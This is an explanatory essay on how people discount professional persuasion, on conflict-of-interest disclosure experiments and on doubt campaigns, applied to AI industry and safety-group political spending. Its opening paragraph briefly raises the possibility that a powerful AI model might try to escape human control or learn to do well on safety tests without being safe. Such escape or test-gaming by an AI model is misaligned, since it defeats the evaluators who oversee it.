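More independence wouldn't solve the whole problem. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. An auditor, by contrast, can check a bank's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures mean. Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR continuous access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check Anthropic's training as well as its finished models.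 That should make it harder for Anthropic to choose what the evaluators see, but Gyges objects that they would still have no power to make the company act on their findings.

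## Do people already discount professional persuasion, and can they overdo it?

People already discount persuasion when they recognise it, but they often fail to recognise it, and they suspect the other side more readily than their own. Telling them to be more suspicious of all professional messages about AI would do little to fix either problem, and it could make them disbelieve true claims.

Listeners can also easily apply the same discount twice. Suppose a listener hears five independent pieces of evidence from a campaign and gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 after allowing for its source. Starting from even odds, he should end up 88% sure of the campaign's claim. If he then reads that the campaign tests its messages and halves the weight of each piece (by taking the square root of its ratio), he ends up only 73% sure. The second discount is justified only if he learns something from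 the testing that he hadn't already assumed about a paid campaign.

### What people know about persuasion

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn to cope with attempts to persuade them. In the model, someone facing an advertiser or a salesman draws on what she knows about the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself. Her persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and whether they are fair. She may still decide to go along with a message, because coping with persuasion doesn't always mean resisting it.

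A persuasion tactic means something different to a person once she recognises it. For example, when a New Mexico resident finds out that the smiling woman pictured on the data centre mailer was a stock model, she can learn only about the sender's methods from the picture.

People can have this knowledge and still not use it. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on the research, reports that Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people suspect a persuader's motive depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and whether they have attention to spare. Temperament also matters. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains, and found that they judged brands differently only when the intent to manipulate was neither obvious nor well hidden. Prompting the gain-focused people to be suspicious made them react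 like the loss-focused people, so a reminder can make people wary when they otherwise wouldn't be.

Sponsored articles are especially hard to recognise as advertising. Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, showed 242 people a news page with an article an advertiser had paid for, and fewer than one in ten identified it as an ad. More people recognised it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" instead of something vaguer, and those who did generally thought less of it.

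Viewers of the AI networks' election advertisements know they are watching political advertising and probably discount it. But they can't allow for an AI industry interest that the advertisements don't reveal, and undisclosed payments to influencers are even harder to spot.

### What happens when an adviser admits a conflict of interest?

Disclosure made advice worse in several experiments. The best known appears in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. In it, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Estimators earned more for more accurate guesses.

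Some advisers also earned more for accurate guesses. The others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
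| Average gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Average error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could have been due to chance. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth than when the conflict was hidden. Estimators earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, a difference just short of statistical significance.

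Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and raised their suggestions to compensate. They may also have felt entitled to mislead people who had been given fair warning.

Cain and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000.

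Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated the house-price study and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed. She found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners guess higher or less accurately, or discount the advice more. When she combined her results with the original ones, however, listeners were financially worse off with disclosure. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, marks her replication as successful, which is fair for the advisers' behaviour but somewhat overstates the evidence on listeners.

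A concern for reputation doesn't always prevent biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment with 72 people in which clients rated advisers from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose between them. Advisers earned an extra 50 cents when a client picked a particular jar. They showed no systematic bias when this bonus was undisclosed, but they overvalued the jar when it was disclosed, and clients couldn't fully correct for the bias.

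Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback or could punish bad advice, or when advisers were expected to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They argue that most biased advisers believe what they say. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point applies well to AI risk, because a safety campaigner and an investor can both be sincere and no listener can later check the true probability of a catastrophe.

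A feeling of having given fair warning probably matters less in politics, where an advertiser isn't a viewer's trusted adviser, but exaggerating to offset expected doubt could matter more. Suppose data centres raise electricity bills by 10% and a campaigner expects her audience to halve whatever figure she gives. If she says 20%, listeners who do so reach the right figure and everyone else is misled. If she says 10%, those who halve it believe 5%. Campaigners therefore have a reason to exaggerate when they know their claims will be discounted.

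Warnings can also fail because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from somebody trying to push their answers up, and others that it came from somebody trying to push them down. Students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who knows that a campaign wrote the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs may still overestimate the figure.

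Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* reports six experiments showing that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow his advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when people can decide in private, so it might affect someone talking to a canvasser on the doorstep but should hardly affect someone watching an advertisement at home.

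### How much do people distrust AI companies and their money?

Americans are already sceptical of reassurance about AI. In a March 2026 Blue Rose Research survey of 2,716 people, 67% distrusted leaders' assurances that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 56% distrusted their claim that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone.

These answers don't show that people discount persuasion in general, because someone who already expects job losses will distrust anyone who denies them, whatever the speaker's motive. To tell the difference, Blue Rose would have had to ask the same people whether they trust leaders who say AI *will* cause widespread job losses. If most said yes, they would be pessimistic about jobs rather than wary of persuasion.

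AI companies' money is unpopular as well. In October, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported on a poll in which voters saw it as more toxic than money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. The sponsor was almost certainly Guardrails Action, because *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey by that group with the same result. The survey covered over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

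Guardrails Action belongs to Guardrails Alliance, which wants candidates to refuse this money. The alliance began a campaign against AI-backed candidates in competitive districts the day before Common Dreams published its report (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), so the poll was useful to its sponsor. The poll question, as Landymore describes it, was also slightly misleading, because super PACs can't legally donate to candidates for Congress. They buy advertisements that the candidate may not have wanted, and voters might be more forgiving of that.

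Politico had no such campaign to promote, and its own poll also found broad public scepticism about AI (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026, *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*). Voters acted on similar feelings in November, when 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres counted by Gage went against the industry. The industry's advertising evidently didn't win those voters over, although they may have been thinking about water and electricity rather than who paid for the advertisements.

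So listeners who distrust AI companies don't need a general reminder to be sceptical of them. They are more likely to need help when they can't tell that an AI company is behind a message, or when they like the message.

### Suspecting only the other side

People see bias most easily in messages that go against their own views. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 students the same television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought it was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Each side also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against it.

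People judge expertise in much the same way. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) described a fictional scientist with impressive qualifications and varied only his position on a subject such as climate change. People were far more likely to call him an expert when his position fit their own outlook.

Some of this is reasonable, because a source that contradicts a belief the listener has good grounds for is more likely to be unreliable. But two groups watching the same broadcast can't both be right that it was slanted against them.

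One-sided suspicion can drive people apart even when they hear the same evidence. Suppose Ann thinks it 60% likely that a safety law would do more good than harm, and Bill thinks it 40% likely. Each hears one argument for the law, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and an equally strong argument against it. If they treat the two arguments alike, they stay at 60% and 40%. If each gives full weight to the argument for their own side and dismisses the other as propaganda, Ann goes to 75% and Bill to 25%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 50.

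Telling both of them that professionals tested the arguments might make this worse, since each would probably remember it only when the other side was speaking. Both campaigns in the AI dispute encourage this one-sided suspicion. Leading the Future promises to expose its opponents' misinformation, and Public First Action warns about "Big Tech", but neither has much reason to remind its supporters that it pays consultants too.

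A listener can test himself by imagining the other side using the same tactic. Someone who objects to Build American AI's influencers should ask what he thinks of ControlAI's sponsored videos. He may find a real difference, such as how clearly the posts named their sponsor, but he should be able to say what it is.

### Do general warnings make people better judges?

A warning about manipulation can improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, which researchers call discernment, or it can make them believe less of everything. Suppose a reader believes 70% of the true claims she sees and 40% of the false ones. After a warning, she believes 50% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Both figures fell by 20 points, so her discernment hasn't changed. She makes fewer mistakes than before only if more than half of the claims she sees are false.

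| Out of 100 claims | Mistakes before the warning | Mistakes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 true, 10 false | 31 | 47 |
| 50 true, 50 false | 35 | 35 |
| 10 true, 90 false | 39 | 23 |

Blanket scepticism therefore helps people who see mostly falsehoods and harms people who see mostly truth.

Experiments have found that some interventions make people more sceptical of everything, while others help them tell true from false. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested tips for spotting false news, similar to ones Facebook had published. Belief in false headlines fell by more than belief in mainstream ones, so Americans' discernment improved by about 26%. The tips told people what to look for, such as whether other outlets were reporting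 the same story, which may be why they worked better than a general warning.

Researchers still disagree about whether games and videos that teach common manipulation tricks help people tell true news from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of such games and concluded that players became more likely to call news false but no better at judging which news was false. Simchon and colleagues later combined 33 experiments on this kind of training and concluded that it does help people tell true from false, without making them more suspicious overall. The two analyses covered different sets of studies, so the games may work less well than other versions of the training.

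People may already be too sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined studies of about 195,000 people in 40 countries. Participants generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones.

Nearly all of these studies used news headlines, which people can check. Arguments about whether AI will escape human control, or whether a state law will drive companies away, are much harder to check. A warning about such arguments is probably more likely to make listeners doubt all of them, because they have less evidence for deciding which to believe.

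### Doubt as a product

The tobacco industry only needed people to think that nobody knew whether cigarettes were safe. In January 1954, on the advice of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to fund research. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

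Opponents of climate policy used the same approach. A plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute in 1998 counted it as a victory if average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty. He also recommended saying "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming".

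In the disputes over climate and smoking, the side that was right about the science also hired professional persuaders. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection announced a $300 million advertising campaign in 2008. In 2000 an American anti-smoking foundation launched the "truth" campaign, in which advertising agencies made commercials for teenagers about how cigarette companies had manipulated the public. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in teenage smoking between 1999 and 2002. It used professional persuasion to teach people to distrust one industry's persuasion, and for good reasons.

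A rule of discounting both sides equally would have helped the cigarette makers. Suppose a smoker starts from even odds that smoking causes cancer. The health campaign's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour, and the industry's has a ratio of 1.5 against, so he should end up 86% sure. If he halves the weight of both because professionals presented them, he will be only 71% sure, and if he needs to be 80% sure before giving up cigarettes, he will keep smoking. The equal discount takes more away from the side with more evidence, which leaves him closer to even odds.

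A specific warning can avoid this. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. This raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points, but the gain almost vanished when they also saw a petition claiming to show that thousands of scientists disagreed. Warning people beforehand that some groups falsely suggest that scientists are divided preserved about a third of the gain, and explaining what was wrong with this petition preserved about two thirds. Participants needed to know why the petition was bad evidence, and they couldn't have learned that from a general distrust of campaigners.

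### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

The Campaign Legal Center describes the AI industry as following "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma" in its spending on elections and lobbying. The comparison of political methods is fair, but it doesn't show whether AI is as dangerous as its critics say. By the time the cigarette makers published their statement, researchers had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers, and there is no such record for AI and extinction.

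We also know that the people raising the alarm about tobacco and climate were right, whereas campaigners against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were wrong. Vaccine makers had a financial interest in saying that the vaccine didn't cause autism, but they were right. Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who started the scare in 1998, had taken money from lawyers preparing to sue the manufacturers. General doubt about experts and companies helped the campaigners, and some parents left their children unprotected.

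The two sides are also less clearly divided over AI than they were over tobacco. Cigarette companies publicly denied the danger for decades, whereas several heads of AI companies have warned that their own technology could be catastrophic. A listener can't simply believe the opposite of the industry's position, because Anthropic disagrees with Leading the Future's investors.

It is also harder to say who would benefit from doubt. If voters and legislators believe nobody, Congress will probably pass nothing, which suits a company that wants to build AI without new safety rules. But Leading the Future would not get the federal law it wants to override the states, and existing AI safety laws in states such as California would stay in force.
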